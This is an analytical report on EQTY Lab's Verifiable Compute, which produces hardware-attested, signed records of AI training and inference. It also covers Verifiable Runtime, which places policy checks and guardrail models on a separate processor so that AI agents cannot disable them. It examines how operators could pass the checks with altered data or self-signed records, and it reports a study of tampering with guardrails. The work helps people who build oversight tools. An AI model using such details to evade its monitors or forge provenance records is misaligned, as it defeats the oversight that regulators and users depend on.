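# EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute: hardware-attested certificates for AI training and inference

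## What EQTY Lab announced and the hardware it builds on

Verifiable Compute is a software framework that produces signed, tamper-evident records of the data and code used to train an AI model, test it, or run inference, in which a finished model produces an answer. EQTY Lab, a small company in Los Angeles, announced it on 18 December 2024. The framework depends on security features in Intel's server processors and NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that carry out most AI computation. Most public information about Verifiable Compute comes from EQTY Lab and its partners.

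Someone outside an AI company normally cannot check which data and code produced a model or an answer, because a customer sees only the model's reply. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic described two risks: a service that routes questions between models could secretly substitute a cheaper one, or an attacker could alter the text on its way to the user. A good answer does not rule out either. Training is even harder to observe because it ended before the customer used the model.

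Regulators have the same difficulty. Tina Morrison joined EQTY Lab after 17 years in the federal government, including work regulating health technology. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk given a few months after the announcement, Morrison recalled companies submitting test reports as PDFs, many with pasted screenshots. Officials cannot tell from a screenshot which program ran.

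By May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers had attended a workshop held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. According to FAR.AI's recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), they discussed how third parties can get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without free access to its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or to the machines it runs on. One route is to repeat the computation elsewhere. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a computation was done correctly, reveals nothing else and needs no trusted chip. EQTY Lab uses a third route, confidential computing, where the evidence starts from the chip itself.

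Jonathan Dotan founded EQTY Lab in 2022, according to *RSAC 2025 Innovation Sandbox*, a profile by the security firm NSFOCUS. Filecoin's job-board entry, *EQTY Lab*, lists between 11 and 50 employees. Starling Lab's *Jonathan Dotan* describes him as the founding director of that lab, a centre at Stanford and the University of Southern California, where he leads research on AI, cryptography and human rights. The lab's work included tools for capturing, storing and verifying historical records, according to Sched's *Jonathan Dotan*, a conference biography. Verifiable Compute similarly deals with provenance, but for AI.

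### Hashes, signatures and trusted hardware

The framework combines several older techniques. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file or record that changes if the content changes. Two people with copies of a long contract can check that the copies are identical by comparing hashes over the phone. If one copy has an extra comma, the hashes will differ.

A digital signature ties such a fingerprint to a signer. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A signature copied from one document to a different one fails the check.

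Hashes and signatures show whether a record has changed since someone signed it, but not whether it was true in the first place. A company could run one program and sign the hash of another. Trusted hardware is meant to make this harder by putting the computation and the signing key where the machine's owner cannot reach them.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates running code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. The machine's owner can shut it down but cannot see what is inside the TEE. Cloud companies rent out virtual machines, which are simulated computers, and many of them can share one physical server. A confidential virtual machine runs entirely inside a TEE, with its memory encrypted. Intel's version uses Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), in which the hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the server's own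 operating system never holds and detects attempts to tamper with the contents (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

A remote customer needs some reason to believe that the protected environment exists. Attestation provides a report, signed with a key held in the hardware, that identifies the hardware and software that are running. The checks must eventually rest on a component that is trusted without further verification, called the root of trust. *Roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, adds that these components must be secure by design because everything else relies on them.

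When a confidential virtual machine starts on an Intel processor, the processor's TDX module hashes the machine's initial configuration and firmware and stores the result in a register. Four more registers can record measurements after launch, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of confidential virtual machines in public clouds. On request, the module issues a report, which Intel-supplied software turns into a signed "quote". The quote comes with certificates that lead back to Intel's own certificate authority. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes the same chain and lists further hashes, which cover the machine's configuration and the identity of its owner. Anyone who trusts Intel can therefore check remotely that a particular virtual machine started in a particular state on a genuine Intel platform.

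NVIDIA's version has its own root, a unique key that the company burns into each GPU during manufacture, according to an analysis by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research and Ohio State University, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The GPU derives a second key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. It uses this key to sign a report of 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier compares those hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. The GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, and the two encrypt or sign the data they exchange because the connection between them is untrusted. Gu and colleagues had to piece much of this together from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted traffic,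 because NVIDIA leaves many of the details undocumented.

These reports cover firmware, configuration and the state of a machine at launch. A GPU's report does not identify the dataset or script used to train a model. EQTY Lab presents its product as a way to fill that gap. Morrison argued that conventional attestation proves confidentiality and the environment, and that Verifiable Compute adds proof of "governance, correctness, and computation".

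### The release of 18 December 2024

EQTY Lab (2024) presented the framework as the first hardware-based way to govern and audit AI workflows, and as the result of two years of research with unnamed advisers at Stanford and MIT. Its main parts are a component that signs records of computations, which the company calls a notary, and a system for issuing certificates. EQTY Lab describes the pair as patent-pending, which means it has applied for a patent, but a patent office may still find that the method isn't new.

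The notary is meant to isolate sensitive operations and keep a "tamperproof record of every data object and code computed" in training and inference. "Tamper-evident" would be more accurate, because hashes and signatures let a reader detect a changed record but don't prevent anyone from changing or deleting it. "Every" is also a strong claim, and the company offered no measurement of coverage to support it.

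EQTY Lab also promised real-time checks against a customer's own policies and against regulations such as the EU AI Act. It cited no article of the Act and did not explain how it would turn legal duties into automated checks. If a mandatory control is not met, a "governance gate" halts the AI system. The gate can also send a notification or pass the problem to a customer's existing tools, and the company listed ready-made connections to business and data software from ServiceNow, Databricks and Palantir.

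A system that passes its checks can issue a lineage certificate, which shows how a model or an output was produced. According to EQTY Lab, anyone who receives a certificate can verify it instantly in a browser or have it independently audited, even years after the model produced its results. For a regulator used to receiving screenshots as evidence, this is the most attractive part of the offer. How much the check proves depends on what the certificate contains and who signed it.

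EQTY Lab wrote that it had delivered the product "this month to first clients" in the life sciences, the public sector, finance and media, but it didn't name them. On the same day, Hedera (2024), whose public ledger EQTY Lab uses to timestamp its records, published a post saying the product would launch in the first quarter of 2025. Hedera repeated the sentence almost word for word in a later case study, but changed the launch date to 2026. Early deliveries to a few clients could precede a general launch, but neither company has explained the different dates, and EQTY Lab is the only source for the December deliveries.

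The framework runs in the TEEs of fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors with TDX and extends through confidential virtual machines to NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs. EQTY Lab also planned to support Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation, and announced a deployment on it in 2025.

To show why AI needs such records, EQTY Lab wrote in its release that 91% of organisations had experienced supply-chain attacks on traditional software, in which an intruder corrupts a component that other people build on. The figure has been widely repeated. EQTY Lab credited it to "recent studies" but named none. The most likely source is an early 2024 survey by the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group, in partnership with the security vendor Data Theorem. Data Theorem's *Enterprise Strategy Group Research Reveals 91 Percent of Organizations Have Experienced* gives the same percentage, but for organisations that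 had a software supply-chain "incident" in the past 12 months. That category is broad, and the most common incidents included exploits of misconfigured cloud services, theft of passwords from code repositories, and attacks through flaws in third-party code.

The survey covered 368 professionals, all in North America, according to the DevOps.com article *Cyberattacks Aimed at Software Supply Chains Are Pervasive*. Enterprise Strategy Group's own summary, *The Growing Complexity of Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2024), also applies the 91% to "incidents", although it uses "attack" for some nearby figures. Morrison's talk strengthens the case that this survey is the source, because it gave the number with the survey's 12-month window and mix of public and commercial organisations. NSFOCUS instead credits the figure to EQTY Lab's own research but doesn't cite a study. If the Enterprise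 Strategy Group survey is the source, EQTY Lab dropped the time limit and changed "incidents" to "attacks".

### What Intel and NVIDIA contributed

The announcement exists in two versions that differ on whose product Verifiable Compute is. The Business Wire press release had a heading beginning "EQTY Lab, Intel, and NVIDIA Unveil", which still appeared in the list of company news beneath EQTY Lab (2025), the later release about Blackwell. An archived copy of EQTY Lab's own page, with the same date, has "EQTY Lab Introduces" instead, and its opening paragraph describes the framework as "built on" trusted execution frameworks from the two chipmakers. AIwire's reprint, *EQTY Lab, Intel, and NVIDIA Introduce Verifiable Compute AI Framework* (2024), opens with EQTY Lab acting "in collaboration with" them. The remaining text is nearly identical. EQTY Lab has given no reason for the difference.

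Intel published its own account in *Verifiable Compute*, a post on its community site by Anand Pashupathy, the vice president in charge of its security software and services. Pashupathy calls the framework a collaborative effort but credits EQTY Lab with developing it on top of Intel's confidential computing technologies. Pashupathy is cautious about what comes next, writing that Verifiable Compute "could play" a transformative role and "can integrate" with Intel Tiber Trust Authority, Intel's service for checking attestations. Neither phrase commits Intel to anything, and the second describes an option for customers.

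The evidence from NVIDIA is weaker. In the December release, Pashupathy names both EQTY Lab and its product, but Michael O'Connor, NVIDIA's chief architect for confidential computing, names neither. O'Connor endorses a technology NVIDIA sells, arguing that AI needs confidential computing to verify every component and that securing the boundary in the processor sets a standard. Still, the archived page lists press contacts at both Intel and NVIDIA, so the two firms were more than suppliers mentioned in passing. Morrison went further, describing a completed project with both companies to "embed" the software on their next generation of chips. NSFOCUS calls the technology "jointly developed". Intel's own wording counts against this and is better evidence of Intel's role. Neither chipmaker claims in its statements to have helped design the notary.

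The release's words "embed" and "on-silicon" suggest that the notary is built into the chip, and readers took "embed" literally. TelecomTalk's *EQTY Lab, Intel, and Nvidia Launch Verifiable Compute AI Framework* describes the notary as "embedded directly in hardware". EQTY Lab's more technical sentences describe a framework and notary system that adds a capability to TEEs already available on the chips. Hedera also writes of EQTY Lab's "tooling" and of attestations that originate in TEEs. Both descriptions fit software that runs inside a protected area and draws its credibility from keys in the chip, rather than a notary etched into the circuit.

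*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) recounts that NVIDIA brought TEEs to GPUs in 2023 with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200 and was the first GPU family to have them. A software company doesn't need a special arrangement with NVIDIA to use the feature. Gu and colleagues note that existing AI programs run under it without modification, and Asad and Grunseid, who work at a different company, combined TDX with NVIDIA's confidential mode on Blackwell for their own benchmarks. A customer who buys an H100 gets the GPU's protected mode from NVIDIA but still has to get the notary from EQTY Lab.

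## How a certificate is made and checked

EQTY Lab's December 2024 release referred readers to a white paper on the product's website, but searches in late 2026 found neither that paper nor a patent filing for the notary. Tracing a job through to its certificate therefore requires combining two kinds of documents. Intel and NVIDIA explain how their chips attest to their own state, a standard process for any customer. EQTY Lab explains the records and signatures in an open-source code library, whose public repository dates from January 2026, and in the documentation for its Python software kit. Both describe the 2026 format, which may differ from what the company delivered in 2024.

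Suppose that a company trains a model on rented servers and wants to give a regulator a certificate for it.

### Starting and checking the machine

The company first starts a confidential virtual machine. The machine's firmware and initial contents are hashed, and the processor's quote later attests to these hashes. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, lists what else a verifier can read from the quote. One entry shows whether the machine runs in debug mode, in which the server's own software can read the protected memory. A careful verifier rejects a machine in debug mode even if its hashes match the expected values.

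The quote also has room for 64 bytes that the virtual machine can set, such as a public key or the hash of a longer document. This field is usually used to tie a signing key to a protected machine. At this stage the company has to trust Intel's chip and the keys behind it.

The GPU needs a check of its own. Intel (2026) describes how its Trust Authority service handles the two chips together:

1. A client program collects evidence from the virtual machine and from the GPU's driver, and sends both to Intel.
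2. Intel checks the processor's quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service.
3. NVIDIA compares the evidence with its reference values and returns a signed result.
4. Intel checks the certificate on NVIDIA's result and places the result inside its own signed token.

The company gets one token that covers both chips. In Intel's sample, the token lists the versions of the GPU's driver and firmware, and shows that debugging is off and that no certificate has been revoked. It also shows that the GPU's report contained the right nonce, a random number that the verifier uses only once. Without a nonce, an operator could send an old report from when the machine was in good order.

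Anyone who relies on the token has to trust Intel and NVIDIA both to make the chips and to run the services that check them. Intel's service can check the GPU evidence with a locally deployed verifier instead of forwarding it to NVIDIA, but that verifier still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

Two genuine reports could still come from chips in different machines. Kostal and colleagues therefore include an entry that records whether all the components are provably bound to one another, and its value can be "unknown". They expect a customer to release secrets only if every component is bound and trusted. The result holds only for the moment the client collected the evidence, so adding a GPU later would require a new attestation.

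NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. Once attestation succeeds, the customer can send in secrets such as the key that decrypts a model. Before the GPU accepts work, the operator must also switch it to a "Ready" state with a separate command, according to NVIDIA's documentation for its attestation software.

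EQTY Lab's public documents don't show which verifier Verifiable Compute uses. Pashupathy describes Intel's Trust Authority as optional, and it is unclear who checks the attestations for customers who don't choose it.

### Recording the job

According to *Compute*, a page of EQTY Lab's Python documentation, the record of a computation consists mainly of identifiers for its inputs, code and outputs. Each identifier contains a hash of the item. A programmer can either mark a function, so that the kit records the function's inputs and outputs, or list the items by hand. A final command creates the record.

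The program that runs the job decides what goes into this record. It can point the kit to a file, which the kit reads and hashes, or supply a ready-made identifier for a file that the kit never opens. The kit can even record a computation that didn't happen. EQTY Lab's *Nested Contexts* includes an example script that records a computation named "Summarize Meeting", with a model and a prompt as inputs and a summary as the output, but no model runs and the summary is already typed into the script. The script only demonstrates the format, and the commercial product may capture jobs more strictly inside the protected machine. EQTY Lab's promise to record every data object depends on such capture, but the company's public documentation doesn't describe it.

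The record then goes to a signer. EQTY Lab's open-source library, *eqtylab/integrity* (2026), offers nine signing options. One is "signer-vcomp-notary", evidently Verifiable Compute's notary. The others include software keys and YubiKeys, which are small plug-in security devices. The default settings include the software keys but not the notary.

EQTY Lab's *Signer* describes the notary as a remote signer that a program contacts over a network. This fits Hedera's claim that the 2024 system reached Level 3 of SLSA, an industry scale for how well software build records resist forgery. Level 3 requires, among other things, that user-defined build steps cannot access the signing key. A notary in a separate service could meet that requirement, but Hedera cites no assessment.

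The notary returns the signature as a Verifiable Credential, a format for signed statements defined by the web standards body W3C. The credential identifies the record and the signer. A reader has to trust that only the notary holds the key, and that the notary signs only records of jobs that really ran.

Trusted hardware can support the first of these assumptions. The notary would create its key inside a confidential virtual machine, put the public half (or its hash) into the 64-byte field and request a quote. The quote would show that a machine with particular measurements had presented that key. The library's README and EQTY Lab's signer documentation don't describe this step, so the only support for the link between the notary's key and the chip is the company's own claim.

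### The manifest and its timestamp

A pipeline produces many records. An earlier README for EQTY Lab's *eqtylab/integrity* lists separate types for data, computations and metadata. EQTY Lab's *Assets* lists the kinds of items users can register, including datasets, code, models and benchmark results. Shared identifiers link the records, so if one job's output is another job's input, the same identifier appears in both records.

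The kit groups related records into what EQTY Lab's *Context* calls a context, and exports them as a manifest in JSON, a common text format. Morrison said that the manifest leaves out the model and the data, which would let a company show it to an auditor without revealing trade secrets. However, the 2026 kit exports "statements and blobs", where a blob is a stored piece of content, so a company with confidential data would be wise to check the file before sharing it.

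The manifest's fingerprint then goes to Hedera, a public ledger that assigns it a time, in a step called anchoring. According to NSFOCUS, each message costs about $0.0001, an entry becomes final within three to five seconds, and the ledger stores only fingerprints. The company can therefore keep the manifest private and still show later that it hasn't rewritten it. The reader has to trust Hedera's network to preserve the entry and its time. The 2024 announcements and Hedera's account describe this step, but EQTY Lab's *API Reference* does not include anchoring among the main features of the 2026 kit.

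Hedera gives a practical reason for the timestamp. If researchers discover a flaw in a chip in 2027, every attestation from that chip becomes suspect, but a verifier has more reason to accept one known to date from before the discovery. Hedera makes the same argument for attestations produced after a patch. However, a timestamp alone can't show that an attestation came after the patch, because it proves only that the manifest existed by a certain time. A company could take an old attestation from an unpatched machine and anchor it the day after the patch came out. To rule this out, a verifier would have to check the attestation itself, where Intel's chips report the security version of their protected software.

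### What the browser checks

The regulator receives the certificate and opens it in a browser. The code for opening it is in EQTY Lab's *@eqtylab/integrity-js*, a package the company uses in Lineage Explorer, its visual tool for inspecting a pipeline. Version 0.0.2 has two functions, and both run on the regulator's own computer.

One function checks the hash. It takes a record in JSON-LD, a form of JSON that links each term to a definition, and rewrites it in a standard order so that copies with the same facts in a different order give the same hash. It then computes the hash with the BLAKE3 algorithm and compares it with the identifier in the record. The other function checks the signature, confirming that the credential refers to this record and that the signature matches the signer's public key.

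Neither function examines an Intel quote or an NVIDIA report. The signer's identifier contains the public key, so the browser can check a signature without consulting anyone. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a notary's key inside a protected machine from a key on a laptop. The example in EQTY Lab's *Basic Workflow* creates an ordinary software key, runs a short function and exports a manifest, all without trusted hardware. Records made this way should pass both checks.

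To connect the signature to a chip, the regulator would need the quote for the notary's machine. They would check the quote against Intel's certificates and look for the notary's key in the 64-byte field. They would also need to know the genuine notary software's measurements. NVIDIA publishes reference values for its GPUs, but only EQTY Lab or someone with access to its software could supply them for the notary. Phala, another confidential computing vendor, publishes part of such a procedure for its own service. Its customers verify the quote against Intel's data and confirm that the custom field contains the expected value.

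This check may happen somewhere else. The notary service could inspect the machine's attestation before signing, Intel's Trust Authority could do it for customers who connect it to Verifiable Compute, or an auditor could do it by hand. EQTY Lab's public documents don't show which of these happens, if any. Until they do, readers can take a pass in the browser to mean only that the record is intact and the holder of a certain key signed it.

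### A worked example

In the following invented example, a company trains model M on dataset D with training code C, then tests M to get benchmark result B. The notary signs a record of each job. Real identifiers are much longer.

| | Training record | Benchmark record |
|---|---|---|
| Record's identifier | 91c4 | 3b7e |
| Input | D = 7a41 | M = 5e2f |
| Code | C = c093 | Scoring code = d81a |
| Output | M = 5e2f | B = 20b6 |
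| Signer | Notary's key | Notary's key |

The identifier 5e2f links the two records, so a regulator can trace the benchmark result to the model, and from there to the dataset and the code.

Some months later the company changes one row of D and presents the new file as its training data. The altered file has the hash e66d instead of 7a41. Both browser checks still pass, because they examine only the records, which have not changed. Comparing the file's hash with the input hash in the training record reveals the change, but the regulator can do this only with access to the file or help from someone who has it.

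The company might try to hide the mismatch by writing e66d into the training record. The browser's hash check then fails, because the record's contents no longer produce the identifier 91c4. If the company also replaces the identifier, the hash check passes but the signature check fails, because the notary's credential still refers to 91c4.

As a last resort, the company can sign the new record with its own key. Both browser checks then pass. The regulator can still catch the change, either by knowing the notary's real key and seeing that a different one signed the record, or by finding that the manifest no longer matches its fingerprint on Hedera. The benchmark record remains valid because it refers to the model, not to the training record.

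### The governance gate

A certificate gives a regulator information after the job has run, whereas the governance gate is supposed to intervene early enough to stop the job. EQTY Lab has given few details of how the 2024 version works. According to NSFOCUS, a company writes its rules as code in Governance Studio, another EQTY Lab product.

Such a gate can act only on conditions that a computer can test. In the example above, a rule could require every training set to be on a list of approved identifiers. The altered file would not be on the list, so the gate could stop the job before training began. Another rule could hold back the model until B reached a minimum score. A rule that training data must be fair is harder to write, because someone first has to decide how to measure fairness and what score is good enough. NSFOCUS writes that a company can code the transparency requirements of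 the EU AI Act into a policy, but it doesn't give an example.

The gate also needs control over something the job can't run without. At startup, the standard hardware provides this by letting an operator withhold the model's decryption key or leave the GPU out of its Ready state. Halting a running system is harder, because the gate has to keep monitoring it from a place where the system cannot switch the gate off.

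EQTY Lab (2026) addressed this problem in March 2026 with Verifiable Runtime, a product for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It runs the policy checks on NVIDIA's BlueField, a separate processor in the server with its own computing resources and direct access to the memory in which the agent runs. BlueField also signs attestations with its own keys. EQTY Lab says the agent cannot compromise the checks through "any software-based attack", but it published no test results with that claim.

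The new gate can apply both fixed rules and guardrail models, which are AI models that evaluate an agent's behaviour. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same facts. A guardrail model may evaluate an action incorrectly, and BlueField's signature on the result would still be valid.

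## Demonstrations, speed claims and deployments

EQTY Lab's most detailed public demonstration involves MindEye2, a model that uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of brain activity to reconstruct the image a person was looking at. Morrison showed records of the model's pipeline in the talk that FAR.AI published on 31 May 2025. Such scans are private medical data, so an auditor may have to check the model without seeing them.

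### What the MindEye2 records contained

MindEye2 produces its images in several stages, including one in which a general-purpose image generator refines the output, according to *From Brain Embeddings to Refined Images* (2025), a HackerNoon repost of part of the MindEye2 paper. This makes the images look better but hardly changes their scores on standard metrics. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from a good benchmark score whether the operator ran this stage, but could tell from a record of the pipeline, because the stage would have its own code and output.

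The MindEye2 records covered training, tuning, benchmarks and inference. Morrison displayed them in Lineage Explorer. Without receiving the model or the data, an auditor could see there that the work ran on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina, what data went into training, and that the benchmarks succeeded. Morrison added that EQTY Lab had verified the benchmarks without rerunning the pipeline, which could save an auditor a lot of computing time.

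However, Morrison mentioned no outside organisation that had checked the records, and gave no benchmark scores, GPU model or running time. FAR.AI's page has a transcript but no manifest, so its readers can't run even the browser checks. It's also unclear where the location came from, because standard attestation reports identify hardware and software, not places. Someone may have typed "North Carolina" into a record, or the system may have obtained it in a way Morrison didn't describe.

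### The 10% overhead

Morrison put the cost of Verifiable Compute at "only 10% of the compute asset", which FAR.AI's summary described as 10% "compute overhead". On that reading, a 100-hour job would take about 110 hours. Morrison did not explain how EQTY Lab measured this. It is also unclear whether the 10% includes running the chips in confidential mode or only the notary's additional work.

Other companies have measured confidential mode by itself. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on its Blackwell Ultra GPUs with Intel TDX, both with and without confidential mode. Confidential mode reduced throughput, the amount of text produced per second, by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the number and length of the requests. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only 2 of its 14 test settings reached that level, and the average loss was nearly 4%.

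Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reduces inference speed on Blackwell GPUs by about 1–3% when well configured, but by 30–40% with software as shipped. The GPU still calculates at almost full speed, and most of the delay comes from communication between the processor and the GPU. Each command the processor sends takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one submission, the step took 1.04 times as long.

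Training on eight GPUs had a higher overhead, 10–13%, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they exchange with one another. Morrison's 10% is therefore plausible for a pipeline that includes training. But neither set of tests included EQTY Lab's software, which also has to hash datasets and get records signed. Asad and Grunseid also did not measure attestation or startup. Verifiable Compute's total overhead could therefore be higher than that of confidential mode alone, especially for jobs with many large files.

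### The 400,000-fold claim

In July 2025, EQTY Lab announced at the RAISE Summit in Paris that Verifiable Compute was running on Blackwell. It also made a much larger speed claim, listing "over 400,000x performance boosts compared to conventional methods" among the release's key takeaways. It gave no baseline, workload or test conditions for the figure and did not repeat it elsewhere in the release.

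Hedera's *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) gives the speedup relative to "conventional cryptographic methods", a more plausible baseline than AI models running on older GPUs, since those models can't sensibly run 400,000 times faster on Blackwell. The wording suggests zero-knowledge proofs, the mathematical alternative to trusted hardware. In May, Morrison had similarly described other technology in the field as "much more computationally intensive".

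Suppose that a computation takes 1 second without verification. With Morrison's 10% overhead, it would take 1.1 seconds under Verifiable Compute. A method that takes 400,000 times as long as Verifiable Compute would need 1.1 × 400,000 = 440,000 seconds, or about five days.

Zero-knowledge proofs of large models now take much less computation than this. In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes one exact set of weights. For each reply, a GPU then produces a proof that those weights generated it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A customer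 can check a proof in about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. A single H100 GPU could prove about 110 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per second. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this took 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally. If Verifiable Compute takes 1.1 times the normal GPU time, FlashProve takes about 64 to 86 times as much GPU time as Verifiable Compute.

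| Method | Cost relative to plain computation | GPU time for a job that normally takes one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Compute, using Morrison's 10% | 1.1 times | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| FlashProve | 70 to 95 times | About 3 to 4 days |
| Baseline implied by the 400,000-fold claim | 440,000 times | About 50 years |

EQTY Lab made its claim 16 months before FlashProve came out, and some earlier methods may have been that slow. According to Constantin, the only previous proof of the same Llama model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number, so it is roughly 5,700 times faster. If the earlier proof used comparable hardware, it took about 400,000 to 540,000 times as long as running the model. EQTY Lab's implied baseline falls within that range, but there is no evidence that the company used this proof for its comparison.

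Other earlier methods were faster. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes zero-knowledge approaches as "thousands of times slower" than ordinary inference. Verifiable Compute's speed advantage over those approaches would also be in the thousands. The 400,000-fold figure may have been accurate for an unusually slow baseline, but it is a poor guide for customers choosing a method in late 2026.

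The comparison with FlashProve is still rough. Morrison's 10% comes from an image-reconstruction pipeline on unspecified hardware, while Anthropic measured inference with one language model on an H100. FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens and doesn't prove anything about how the model was trained. It proves finished replies in batches, so the proofs arrive late. A batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

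Someone who relies on a Verifiable Compute certificate has to trust Intel, NVIDIA and EQTY Lab's notary. FlashProve needs no trusted chip, and its extra GPU time is roughly what it takes to avoid that trust. Its users still depend on the software being correct. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match.

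### Who has used it

In their public announcements, EQTY Lab and its partners name no customer that uses Verifiable Compute in its routine work. The known projects have reached different stages:

| Organisation or project | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First clients, unnamed | Delivered; use unknown | EQTY Lab reported deliveries in December 2024 |
| SCAN, a British cloud provider | Deployed; customer use unknown | EQTY Lab developed the Blackwell version on SCAN's cloud |
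| Accenture's public-sector AI lab in Brussels | Testing and deployment announced | EQTY Lab described both as future plans in July 2025 |
| Verifiable Governance and Sovereignty for AI Agents | Launched and demonstrated; customer use unknown | Hedera described a demonstration in Washington |

SCAN has the strongest claim to a working deployment. Its chief executive, Elan Raja, called the company the first infrastructure provider to deploy Verifiable Compute on Blackwell and told customers they could "now" use the hardware protections. SCAN also supplied the machines on which EQTY Lab developed the software, so a deployment could exist without paying customers. Raja named none and gave no usage figures.

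Accenture, a consulting firm, planned to use Verifiable Compute in AI agents for the public sector and defence. The system would certify that an agent met legal and geographical limits before it went into service, and register the result on Hedera. The July 2025 release doesn't name a government that had agreed to use the system.

The partnership later led to a product. On 30 October, Jengar (2025) reported in *EQTY Lab Integrates AI Governance Solution on Hedera Blockchain* that EQTY Lab had launched Verifiable Governance and Sovereignty, which records the actions of AI agents on Hedera's ledger. Derrick, in *EQTY Lab launches verifiable AI governance solution on Hedera*, says it runs on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud and is aimed at government, public safety and critical infrastructure.

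At NVIDIA's GTC DC conference in Washington, the partners demonstrated the system with a tabletop exercise, in which participants work through a simulated crisis. Hedera describes the exercise as training for government staff who would supervise AI agents during emergencies and cyberattacks. It could show officials how the records might help them, but it isn't evidence that the system has worked in a real emergency. Accenture was still developing implementation guides and pricing models, which suggests the offer wasn't yet ready for routine sale.

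Hedera wrote in a December 2024 post that EQTY Lab had worked with a dozen government agencies across Europe, the Middle East and Africa to develop Verifiable Compute. The only government it named was that of the United Arab Emirates, which had supported the research as early as June 2023 through a joint project to release an AI model called ClimateGPT. Hedera did not report that any of the agencies had adopted Verifiable Compute.

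The launch date remains unclear. Hedera published a case study eleven months after the reported deliveries to first clients. It says at the start that EQTY Lab "has launched" Verifiable Compute, but at the end it refers to "its launch in 2026" as a future event. Without a named client or a product version, outsiders can't tell which is right.

### Verifiable Runtime

EQTY Lab's next product, Verifiable Runtime, announced in March 2026, moved part of the system off the main processor and GPU. It uses BlueField, a separate NVIDIA processor that AI agents cannot access, to check the agents' behaviour. EQTY Lab called the announcement a launch, but also wrote that its founder, Jonathan Dotan, had presented a "roadmap to launch" the product at NVIDIA's GTC conference. It described its demonstration there, with NVIDIA's OpenShell software, as the first step on that roadmap.

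The product is meant to show who authorised each action as well as what the agent did. This matters when one agent passes work to another. For example, if a purchasing agent asks a payment agent to send money, the payment agent needs to know whether a person with the right authority approved the purchase. EQTY Lab calls the record of these permissions a delegation chain. The company also plans to keep passwords and other credentials where the agent can't reach them directly.

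EQTY Lab promises all this at "near-zero cost to the system", because BlueField has its own processors and can read the agent's memory directly. This would leave the main processor and GPU free for other work, but the customer still has to pay for BlueField and its electricity. Guardrail models would take up some of BlueField's limited computing capacity, and an agent that has to wait for approval will take longer to complete each action. The company published no figures for the added expense, computing load or delay.

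NVIDIA's support was more specific than in 2024, when its representative named neither EQTY Lab nor Verifiable Compute. This time Ofir Arkin, a senior cybersecurity architect at NVIDIA, named both the company and the product. He described how Verifiable Runtime uses BlueField and Argus, NVIDIA's threat-detection software, but gave no test results or performance figures. EQTY Lab named no customers for Verifiable Runtime, and searches in December 2026 found no newer EQTY Lab product announcement.

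## What the certificates cannot prove

Searches in December 2026 found no independent test of Verifiable Compute. The main outside assessment that names EQTY Lab is still the NSFOCUS profile, which is favourable. Most of the relevant criticism is of Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, or of attestation as a method, by researchers who did not examine EQTY Lab's software. It applies to Verifiable Compute by inference, because the credibility of its certificates depends on that hardware. EQTY Lab may have added protections that it hasn't described publicly.

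### A true record of a poor check

A certificate can show that a company ran a safety check without showing that the check was any good. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They ran an AI agent inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud, with a guardrail that screened its answers. For each answer, the TEE signed a report containing a hash of the guardrail's code and a hash of the question and answer, so a user could confirm that this exact guardrail had run. The researchers then made 210 attempts to tamper with the guardrail's code, the signed report or the answer, and verification caught all of them.

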